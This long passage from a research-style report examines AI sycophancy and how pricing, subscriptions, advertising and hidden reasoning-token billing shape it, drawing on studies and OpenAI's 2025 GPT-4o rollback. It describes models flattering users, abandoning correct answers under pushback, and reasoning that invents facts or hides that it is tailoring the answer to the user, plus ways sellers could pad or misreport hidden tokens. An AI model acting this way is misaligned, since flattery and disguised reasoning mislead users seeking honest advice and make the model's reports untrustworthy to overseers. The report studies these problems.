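If users wanted more and more flattery, newer models might be expected to be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the main consumer chatbots in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no upward trend since 2024, with an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year that is indistinguishable from zero. None of the models was as sycophantic as the more flattering AI version in the experiment.

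This evidence covers only first replies about the 30 decisions. A model could have become more flattering in long personal conversations, or more likely to give way when a user objects, without affecting the trend.

Companies may still have an incentive to flatter despite a flat trend. If current models already give users about as much validation as they like, a company would gain nothing by adding more but could lose users by offering less. Conlon and Schwardmann consider their results consistent with companies having already adjusted their models to users' tastes. OpenAI's withdrawal in 2025 of an update that users found too agreeable also suggests an upper limit on how much flattery users want. The incentive may therefore be to keep the flattery that models already have, and a company that switched to something like Naveed and Fain's objective version might receive lower ratings.

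### From reuse to payment

No published experiment appears to charge people for each AI answer while varying how flattering the answers are. The closest evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 participants from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. They rated each conversation out of 100 and named the most they would pay for a week's subscription, from $0 to $10.

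Kirk and colleagues used a procedure that normally gives people a reason to bid honestly. The bidder buys the subscription at a randomly drawn price if that price is below her bid, and otherwise buys nothing. She can therefore lose, but not gain, by bidding more or less than the subscription is worth to her. In this experiment, however, the purchase was hypothetical, and nobody had to pay.

Two of the models had extra training on people's preferences. Participants bid 43 and 33 cents a week more for these than for the standard model. They bid 22 cents less for a fourth model, which had no extra training but had a description of the user in its instructions. The two trained models were more sycophantic than the other two, by half a point on a ten-point scale, but they also wrote longer and more specific answers and were more likely to act like a friend.

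By a rough calculation, sycophancy would explain about a sixth of the 6.9 points by which the trained models outscored the other two. When Kirk and colleagues held length and the other traits constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more rating points, so half a point would account for about 1.1. If the same share applied to the bids, the extra flattery would be worth about 8 cents a week. Greater specificity explains about twice as much. These are correlations, so even the 8 cents may reflect something else that people liked about the more sycophantic answers.

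Approval seems to predict which model people would pay most for, since people gave their highest rating and highest bid to the same model 72% of the time. But ratings and bids matched people's behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first or most, only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks among the four models. One of the two trained models received higher ratings and bids than the standard one, but not more messages.

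Under per-query pricing, revenue depends on the number of messages people send. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in conversation length between the objective and flattering versions. Policy discussions averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective version and 3.28 with the strongly flattering one, so there is no sign that people asked more questions within a conversation when flattered. However, participants could send at most seven messages and had no personal problem to solve. People asking about their own lives might behave differently.

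Willingness to reuse a chatbot is a better guide to subscription renewals. If Conlon and Schwardmann's reuse choices were return rates and each visit earned 50 cents, as in the earlier repeat-sale example, a customer of the more flattering chatbot would be worth about 6 cents less than a customer of the ordinary one. A customer of GPT-5.2 would be worth about 22 cents more than a customer of GPT-4o. But participants who turned down a chatbot got another one for free, while subscribers who cancel may go without or have to pay another provider. The researchers also carried out the choice for only 1% of participants, so participants had little reason to think hard about it.

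Before most decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people whether they would rather use a chatbot now or save the conversation for later. People wanted help more often with complex problems and with problems that had a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. So when conversations were limited, people tended to use them where information was most useful. A price per question might have a similar effect, since it would also limit conversations, but the experiment didn't test prices.

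Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a trial that comes closer to testing payment. They planned for 800 people to answer multiple-choice questions and then rate AI answers that were randomly right or wrong and randomly agreed or disagreed with them. Some participants would learn the correct answer before rating, and others only afterwards. This could show whether people take agreement as a sign of accuracy or simply enjoy it, because people who already know the AI was wrong should favor agreement only if they enjoy it.

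The trial also measures how much people would pay for an AI that fits their ratings. Because this is one price for a whole assistant, the result would be better evidence about subscriptions than about charging for each answer.

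## What buyers of deeper AI reasoning receive

A customer who pays by the token is mostly buying reasoning, while a subscriber is buying a whole assistant. Sellers usually hide the reasoning, so the per-token customer has to judge her purchase from the answer and the bill. She can't tell from these whether the model did the work she paid for, or whether it tested her view or argued for it.

### Paying for hidden text

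*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the record of one request to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, to solve a short problem about the speed of a ship. Of the 2,950 tokens the model generated, 326 were the answer and 2,624 were reasoning. OpenAI billed both at the same rate. The record gives the number of reasoning tokens but not their content, although sellers often provide a short summary of the reasoning.

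This proportion is not unusual. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token in four OpenAI models. Google, like OpenAI, bills for hidden reasoning. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which compares models on legal documents, included hidden reasoning in its cost calculations for both companies' models.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that when models reasoned before answering, reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost. The share was lower at low effort settings and for tasks with long answers. On graduate-level science questions, reasoning's share rose from 76.7% to 85.5% when GPT-5.5 went from high effort to the next level up. If the other costs stayed the same, the customer's total bill rose by about 60%. Higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy.

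The price per token doesn't reflect this extra cost. In September 2026, for example, xAI's Grok 4.20 cost $2.50 per million output tokens whether reasoning was on or off, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026).

### When the cheaper model costs more

List prices are also an unreliable guide to which model will cost less. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on 12 tasks, including mathematics, programming and science questions. They compared every pair of models on every task, and in 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total bill was 38% higher.

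The main cause of these reversals is that models differ in how much they reason. In an earlier version of the study, which covered nine tasks, Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without reasoning tokens. The average number of reversals fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 comparisons per task. On a competition problem about a lottery, for example, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both gave the right answer, and the visible parts of their answers were about equally long. Gemini's price per output token was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, but its answer cost about 2.5 times as much.

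A reversal, where the model with the lower list price costs more to use, is not a sign of overcharging. A plumber who charges less per hour but works slowly can also send a larger bill. The most extreme reversal, a factor of 28, seems to compare a model that reasoned at length with one that did not. Chen and colleagues give an example of a factor of 6.2 among models that all used extended reasoning.

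List prices were a better guide for open-ended chat, the kind of task closest to personal advice. In the earlier version, only 3 of the 28 chat comparisons were reversals, against 9 of 28 on a broad set of exam questions. But these comparisons use totals over many questions, and someone who asks a single question faces more uncertainty. When Chen and colleagues sent the same question to the same model repeatedly, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

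Suppose the woman with the catering plan asks GPT-6.2 Astra whether to resign, and the model may use between 3,000 and 29,000 reasoning tokens. At Astra's rates, the same question with a reply of the same length would cost between 16 cents and $1.20. She could not tell whether a more expensive reply reflected a more careful look at her finances or chance variation in how many tokens the model used.

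### Naming the effort setting

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) tested what a customer gets by changing the effort setting on one model, which comparisons between models don't show. The test used Claude Sonnet 5 and 30 problems from a mathematics competition. Moon sent each problem five times with high effort requested and five times with the setting left out, keeping the rest of the request the same.

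| Request | Correct answers | Average cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort named | 139 of 150 | 8.0 cents | 8.7 cents |
| Effort left out | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |

The cost difference was statistically significant, but the accuracy difference was not. The true effect on accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 4.7.

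Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default effort for Sonnet 5, so both requests should have bought the same depth, and comparing them does not test whether deeper reasoning is worth its price. Moon always put the request that named high effort first in the queue, so a temporary condition of the service may explain the difference in cost. Whatever the cause, customers paid about 15% more for what the documentation describes as the same setting, and they could not have told from the answers.

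Moon also compares low and high effort on an older model, GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved four of five problems at both settings, at an average cost of 1.0 cent with low effort and 4.1 cents with high. Five easy-to-grade problems are far too few to show that the extra reasoning was worthless.

One problem in the main study suggests that a high setting sometimes buys only a chance of deep reasoning. When the request specified high effort, the model gave several wrong answers, some costing less than a tenth of a cent, and one correct answer that cost 39 cents. When it left the setting out, all five answers were wrong and cost less than a tenth of a cent each. Moon chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

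Customers can also buy depth by choosing a more expensive model. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 problems at 2.3 cents each, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents each. Using Fable for the whole set would have cost an extra $5.78, or $2.89 for each additional correct answer, although a difference of two problems could easily be due to chance. The cost of each additional correct answer can't be calculated this way for personal advice.

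### What sellers could gain by misreporting

Hidden reasoning allows all three kinds of cheating in the credence-goods model. Sun and colleagues warn that a seller could report tokens the model never generated, tell the model to think in as many steps as possible, or quietly use a cheaper model. They don't present evidence that any company has done these things.

A seller earns more per token by inventing tokens than by padding the output with unnecessary ones, because it keeps the full price of an invented token and only the mark-up on one it has to generate. But inventing tokens is much more clearly fraud, so a seller that wanted to raise its income would probably find padding safer.

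However, some evidence suggests that padding is not widespread. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. If companies that hide their models' reasoning routinely padded it, the opposite pattern would be more likely. Nous Research suggests that companies with closed models train them to use fewer tokens in order to cut costs.

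Sellers could misreport the number of tokens even in text that the customer can see. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can correspond to different sequences of tokens. A model might generate "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the seller could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

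Sellers could be required to disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, so that an unusual way of splitting the text into tokens would look suspicious. A seller would then find it hard to identify the longest split that still looks plausible. But Artola Velasco and colleagues developed a quick method for finding longer plausible splits, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running it. They tested the method on open models as a proof of concept, not on real companies' bills.

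Charging by the character removes this incentive. The price is then

charge = price per character × number of characters

"Damascus" has eight characters however the seller splits it into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues also prove that, among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that charge in proportion to characters completely remove the incentive to misreport tokens. This is because a single character can be a token. If a longer token cost less than its characters would separately, the seller could gain by reporting the characters separately, and if it cost more, by reporting them as one token.

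A seller could switch from charging per token to charging per character without changing its average profit. If a token has four characters on average, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. Profit on individual tokens would vary, because a long token costs about as much to generate as a short one but would bring in more money.

Charging by the character would also protect customers from an honest change in how a model divides text into tokens. According to the blog post *llm deprecations and price changes*, Claude Opus 4.7 may use about 35% more tokens than earlier models for the same text. A customer's bill could therefore rise even if the price per token and the answers stayed the same.

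Per-character pricing stops a seller from profiting by splitting words into more tokens. But the seller would still earn more from longer text, and could still exaggerate the length of hidden reasoning because a customer can count characters only in text she can see.

Customers could instead estimate how much reasoning an answer needed. Wang and colleagues trained a model to do this from the question and the visible answer, counting an estimate as correct if it came within 33% of the true length. In one test, its estimates were correct 64% of the time, while simpler methods stayed below 50%. They used reasoning from open models, so they knew its true length. Auditing a real service would require the seller to supply examples of its own model's reasoning.

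Reasoning length varies so much between runs that a single bill would rarely provide convincing evidence of cheating. Someone with one 64-cent bill also has little to gain from an audit, while a large customer could compare thousands of bills and would have more reason to do so. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a test of OpenAI's o3 model cost $66,772, and exaggerating the hidden tokens by 30% would have added more than $12,000.

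Like unequal mark-ups, these billing problems give the seller no direct reason to favour a flattering answer.

### Does reasoning reduce sycophancy?

Deeper reasoning might make advice more candid by giving a model time to detect that the user is wrong. It might also give the model more material to support the user's view. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found step-by-step reasoning made sycophancy worse.

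Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found mostly the first effect. They gave six older models about 3,100 questions with correct answers and about as many without, such as everyday moral dilemmas. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. Some prompts added that the user thought a particular answer might be right, and others attributed that suggestion to a Stanford professor.

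The table shows how often a model switched to a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, on factual questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion.

| Model | User's suggestion, direct | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
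| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models, sometimes substantially, but it roughly doubled the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted the user's wrong answer. The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret because that model reasons internally even when prompted for a direct answer.

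All of the models were more sycophantic on questions without a correct answer, with or without reasoning. Those questions are closer to asking whether to leave a job. The models also gave in more often on factual questions they had first got wrong, which suggests that they are easier to sway when unsure.

Feng and colleagues then examined the three smallest models' reasoning when it ended in a sycophantic answer. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then switched to the user's at the end. Less often, it contained invented facts or calculation errors that supported the user's answer. On questions of opinion, the models usually listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out the drawbacks.

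Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning can mask sycophancy. Reasoning that followed a suggestion had about the same length, vocabulary and emotional tone as reasoning without one. A customer who received a long, orderly argument for starting a catering business could not tell from its style whether the model had considered the case against it.

### Reconsidering and giving way

A user may also object to an unwelcome answer. The model then needs to correct itself if it was wrong and hold firm if it was right. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both by asking small open models multiple-choice questions and then telling them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a reply under either a short or a long limit before giving a final answer. The short limit was 96 tokens for the Qwen models and 256 for OLMo, and the long limit was 1,024 for all models.

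| Model and questions | Right answers abandoned, short → long | Wrong answers corrected, short → long | Change in accuracy after the objection, short → long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, exam questions | 8.4% → 13.6% | 12.3% → 43.2% | −1.3 → +5.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B, exam questions | 13.0% → 12.6% | 21.8% → 43.1% | −2.6 → +3.8 points |
| Qwen3 4B, school science | 3.6% → 3.6% | 21.3% → 49.6% | −0.1 → +3.9 points |
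| OLMo 2 7B, exam questions | 16.9% → 19.7% | 27.3% → 33.7% | +1.2 → +2.2 points |

With more room to reason, the models corrected many more of their mistakes but did not get better at defending right answers. A test that counted only abandoned right answers would not have shown the benefit.

Whether an objection helps overall depends on how often the model was right in the first place:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

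Here a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. The smaller Qwen model first answered 66% of the exam questions correctly. With long replies, objections would have raised its accuracy from any starting point below 76%. If it had started at 95% with the same c and k, objections would have lowered its accuracy by about 11 points.

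Someone who pays for a better model therefore gets one that has more right answers to abandon when it gives way. Stronger models probably abandon fewer right answers than these models did, but they also have fewer mistakes to correct. The replies in Lee's experiment were also visible text from small models with their separate reasoning mode switched off, so the results may not carry over to hidden reasoning in a large commercial model.

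A model's tone was a poor guide to whether it had changed its answer. When OLMo wrote long replies, it opened 80% of them with a concession such as an apology, but it abandoned only about 20% of its right answers. If the woman objects to being told to wait, the model may apologise and still give her the same advice.

### The length of reasoning in newer models

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about images such as clock faces, medical slides and mathematical figures. For each model, the study kept only the questions that model could answer correctly, then had a simulated user assert a wrong answer. The user either just stated it, expressed confidence in it, or claimed that an authority or most other people agreed.

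Islam and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and whether its answer was sycophantic, and the direction of the correlation varied between models. Deeper reasoning could still reduce sycophancy. Models tend to reason longer about difficult questions, on which they may also be easier to sway, and this could hide the benefit. A better test would run the same questions at randomly assigned effort levels.

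Differences between models were much larger. When the wrong claim came with the question, the average rate of sycophantic answers ranged from 17% for Gemini 3 Flash to 60% for Mistral Small 4. Only Mistral and Grok 4.2 ran at high effort, and Grok's rate was 37%. A high effort setting therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to pressure, and a customer who wants candour may gain more by changing models than by paying for more reasoning on the same one.

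The content of the reasoning does matter. In a further experiment with three of the models, Islam and colleagues took cases where the model had given in to the user and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure. They left the user's wrong claim in place and asked for a new answer. This corrected 79% of the sycophantic answers on the mathematical questions, but only 31% on the medical slides.

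Good reasoning therefore seems to protect best against sycophancy when the model has to work out the answer in steps. The catering question partly requires this, because it involves a budget. But whether the woman should take the risk is a matter of judgement, and good reasoning may do less to prevent sycophancy there.

In this study, sycophancy usually appeared in both the reasoning and the answer, at rates that differed by only about 1.4 percentage points on average. Someone who read the full reasoning and knew the right answer could therefore usually see where the model became sycophantic. Most commercial services show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which makes both the advice and the bill harder to check.

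### From test questions to personal advice

Most of these tests measure only one form of sycophancy, agreement with a wrong answer, so their results may not apply to personal advice. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that the newest models it tested scored so close to zero on a standard test of factual sycophancy that the test could no longer detect an improvement. ELEPHANT, which tests for validation and framing in personal advice, still found sycophancy.

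That comparison tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten posts by people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. The model accepted the writer's framing in half of its replies when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and in none when the prompt gave its reasoning a set structure and required a definite decision. Ten posts is a very small sample, but the result suggests that how a model reasons about a personal problem can matter even when it already reasons step by step.

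Training can also change how models reason. Beigi and colleagues rewarded three small models for each step that brought them closer to the correct answer, and this reduced sycophancy. But the method needs questions with known answers, so it can't be used directly on questions like whether a catering business will succeed, which nobody can answer in advance.

Buyers may pay more and get longer answers without getting better ones, as on Google Answers. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the two models that people rated highest wrote longer answers, but they differed from the others in too many other ways to show that people reward length regardless of accuracy. When the reasoning is hidden, buyers can't see most of the text they pay for, so a label such as "max" or a long wait may impress them more than length does.

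The woman with the catering plan will usually get more tokens if she pays for a higher effort setting. She may also get a more accurate budget, since extra reasoning is most likely to help with calculation. She has much less reason to expect more candour, because no study in this report varied a paid effort setting and measured sycophancy in personal advice. If the model already tends to favour the answer she hopes for, it may use the extra tokens to write a more persuasive case for resigning.

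## How AI companies' revenue reaches the model's behaviour

Unlike an insurance agent, who may earn a commission by agreeing with a client, a language model earns nothing, so a company's revenue can change the model's answers only through decisions that people at the company make. They set targets for the product, choose which feedback to reward in training, and decide which version to release and which model handles each message. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of these decisions producing flattery.

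### Targets and rewards

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a firm to measure how often people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that this was controversial inside the company, where people had cared more about impressive demonstrations than about usage. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

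In an August 2025 interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, published as *Inside ChatGPT*, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, credited roughly a third of the improvement in retention to work on the model itself (transcript: Lenny's Podcast, *Nick Turley*). That work covered both the model's personality and its skill at tasks such as writing and coding, so the estimate doesn't show how much people value a pleasing manner.

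OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training turns such preferences into behaviour. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

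The balance between these signals matters. In a simplified illustration with only two of them, the score for an answer is

score = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. Suppose a candid reply to the woman with the catering plan scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a pleasing one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the candid reply as long as w is below about 44%, and the pleasing one above that. The price she pays appears nowhere in the formula. It can matter only if it influences the weights that the company chooses or the versions it decides to release.

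### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory did so in general.

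OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and tested the most promising ones on a small share of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that it set up a channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning. According to both accounts, the company had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and released the model because of good results with users.

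OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained that the chatbot gave lavish, undeserved praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

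The rollback removed only part of the flattery. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Because users get all of a model's qualities together, a company can keep a flattering model for its other abilities.

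OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, let testers' concerns block a release even when user metrics looked good, and try some updates first with volunteers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

Measuring long-term satisfaction should help where users later find out that the advice was bad. A user who praises a tax answer in April may regret it in June, when the tax office writes to her. But the woman with the catering plan may never learn whether she should have waited, so her satisfaction after three months could still reflect how pleasant the advice was. Long-term satisfaction is also closer than a thumbs-up to what a subscription company needs for renewals.

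In the OpenAI case, user ratings, and probably return rates, appear to have helped make a model more sycophantic. The case does not show an effect of price, because OpenAI did not vary what people paid and earned no money from a thumbs-up. A charity that gave its chatbot away could get the same result from the same training method.

HH's success in testing doesn't prove that users wanted more flattery, because HH differed from the other versions in many ways. People may have returned for its memory or its better answers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's more controlled comparison, people liked the more flattering chatbot slightly less.

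### Whether subscriptions reward time spent

Turley has argued that OpenAI's business model gives it no reason to keep people talking. He told Rachitsky that the company doesn't care how much time users spend in ChatGPT, only whether they still use it after a period such as three months. A week after GPT-5's release, he repeated the argument to the journalist Alex Heath, who quoted him in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* as saying that "the product is free, and if you like it, you subscribe."

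An OpenAI subscriber who gets an answer in two minutes pays the same $20 as one who talks all evening, and costs less to serve. OpenAI therefore has no direct reason to prolong a subscriber's conversation, unlike a psychic hotline that charges by the minute.

But saying "if you like it" also concedes the main objection, since people have to like ChatGPT to subscribe and renew. If pleasing answers raise renewals, as in the earlier repeat-sale calculation, a company selling subscriptions earns more from them, even though it doesn't earn more from long conversations. That gain would appear in retention, the measure Turley prefers.

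Turley told Rachitsky that OpenAI introduced subscriptions to turn away demand when its servers were overloaded, and set the price at $20 after a quick survey on Discord, a chat platform. He only later came to see subscriptions as aligning the company's interests well with its users'. Subscriptions can still create good incentives, but OpenAI did not design them to encourage candour.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users said they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly made GPT-4o available again to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan, so for a time paying gave people access to a more sycophantic model.

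OpenAI's decision to give GPT-4o back to paying users looks like selling flattery, but the evidence is mixed. Turley told Heath that overall use was growing well, so the company was not responding to a visible fall in use. He also said that keeping old models running costs money and that managing a product by short-term metrics usually ruins it. Users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth, or simply a model they were used to, and neither is the same as sycophancy. Still, the paying users who got the model back were presumably the customers OpenAI least wanted to lose.

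Pressure to retain users returned in October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A target for daily users is consistent with Turley's claim about time, because someone who asks one question every morning counts as much as someone who stays for six hours. The target does make frequent return visits a goal, which flattery could help achieve, as could faster answers or better search. The memo shows that the company wanted more use, but not that it was willing to flatter people to get it. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

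The argument also depends on flat fees lasting. In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a March interview, Turley compared an unlimited AI plan to an unlimited electricity plan and said he would be surprised if pricing didn't change. He still emphasized only long-term retention and said that revenue follows from it. But if heavy users paid by usage, their extra questions would bring in revenue instead of only adding to costs, and OpenAI could no longer claim to gain nothing from longer conversations.

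### What advertising changes

When Turley spoke to Heath, ChatGPT had no advertisements. He said it appealed to users partly because no other party stood between them and the best answer for them, and that any advertising would have to preserve this. OpenAI began showing ads on its Free and Go plans in February 2026. By October it had opened them to advertisers in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

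With advertising, an AI company again earns more when people use its model more. If ChatGPT shows ads in a steady share of conversations, a user who asks twice as many questions sees about twice as many ads, so the incentive resembles per-query pricing, except that advertisers pay. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that people on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

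OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence answers and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Reece (2026), a software developer and blogger, doubts that the promise about time spent will last, because a company that makes money from ads finds it hard not to seek more of them. He hopes that ad revenue will stay small compared with subscription revenue.

ChatGPT ads were bringing in money at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. The higher rate may not last beyond the holidays, but even a full year of it would equal only about 9% of that total.

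Ad revenue of $2 billion a year is about $1.67 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure is higher for those who see ads, because the 1.2 billion includes subscribers without ads and people in countries where ads aren't available. If flattery led the average user to ask 10% more questions and ad revenue rose in proportion, OpenAI would gain about 17 cents per user a year. It would gain more from persuading one extra user in a thousand to subscribe to Plus, which at $240 a year would be worth 24 cents per user before costs.

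Advertising therefore probably adds less to the present incentive than the prospect of upgrades. This could change quickly, because advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and that rate had doubled by late November.

Ads also create a commercial interest in what the user does next. If the woman with the catering plan goes ahead, she may need ovens, a van and accounting software, and sellers of all three would like to reach her. If she waits, a recruitment website may want to reach her instead. OpenAI lists choosing business software and looking for a job among the decisions people bring to ChatGPT. Advertisers would therefore not all favour the answer she hopes for, but starting a business probably involves more purchases than staying in a job.

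A company could serve that interest just by training a model to be slightly more encouraging about plans that cost money, without mentioning any product in the answer. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and doing so would break its promise of independent answers. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users can't check such a promise without access to the company's training data and methods.

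Researchers could test whether ads affect a model's answers by sending the same questions from accounts with and without ads. A systematic difference might come from the ads or from the choice of model. Finding no difference would rule out little, because a company that trains one model for everybody would give its subscribers the same altered answers.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that ads have not increased sycophancy, because people in Cheng and colleagues' live chats trusted the flattering chatbot more than the critical one. A model could therefore become less candid without any fall in trust.

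Commission would give OpenAI a stronger interest in users' purchases than ordinary ads would. Turley told Heath that the company was exploring taking a cut when people buy something through ChatGPT. Like the insurance agents in India, OpenAI would earn no commission when ChatGPT advised someone not to buy. Turley said it would be very important that commissions never influenced recommendations, and that he worried users might not believe this even if it were true.

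| Source of revenue | What brings in money | How a pleasing answer could help the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | A renewal or upgrade | The user values the service more |
| Advertising | Ads that users see or respond to | The user returns more often, or goes ahead with a plan that involves purchases |
| Commission | A purchase | The user buys instead of waiting |
| Charge per resolved case | A case recorded as resolved | The customer leaves satisfied, or at least leaves |

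OpenAI says it will also explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. Clearly labelled ads beside an answer don't change the answer itself, but users will find it harder to tell advice from promotion the closer a business's message comes to the conversation.

### Charging for resolved support cases

Sellers of customer-support AI have gone furthest towards charging for results. In 2023, Intercom began charging 99 cents for each case that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. Its competitor Zendesk began charging for automated resolutions in 2024. Salesforce began charging $2 per conversation that year, and in 2025 added an option to pay 10 cents per action, such as looking up an order. Salesforce's customers pay whether or not the problem is solved, so its prices are closer to per-query pricing.

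The meaning of "resolved" determines what the seller has to achieve. The table compares the terms as they stood in 2025.

| Seller | What it charges for | Who or what decides | Whether silence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | A resolved conversation | The customer, by confirming or by leaving | Yes, if the customer leaves without asking for more help |
| Zendesk | An automated resolution | An AI model that reviews the conversation after 72 hours of inactivity | Only if the review finds that the answer solved the problem |
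| Salesforce | A conversation or an action | Nobody has to judge the result | It makes no difference |

A customer may leave a conversation because the answer worked, because she gave up, or because she decided to call instead. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, 300 customers confirm that the answer helped and 300 leave silently, 100 of them with their problem unsolved. At 99 cents each, a seller that counts silence as a resolution would bill for 600 resolutions, or $594, including $99 for the unsolved problems. The business would pay about $1.19 for each problem solved.

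Zendesk's review should remove some of these failures, but the model that does the review can assess only what is in the conversation. If the agent tells a customer that her refund is on its way and she doesn't reply, the conversation looks resolved even if the refund never arrives. Zendesk also both charges the fee and supplies the model that determines whether it is due.

A shop pays for the service, but its customers ask the questions and receive the answers. A customer who wants to return a coat after the deadline may gratefully confirm the answer if the agent says she can. If it says she can't, she may demand a human, and the shop then usually pays no fee. So the charge can reward agreeing with the customer, much as tips and acceptance did on the question-and-answer sites.

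The shop has the opposite interest, because it has to honour the refund or deal with the angry customer. It can also protect itself better than a private user can, because it sets the returns policy, can read a sample of conversations and can compare the number of recorded resolutions with repeat complaints. Over thousands of cases, it would probably notice an agent that kept granting refunds too freely.

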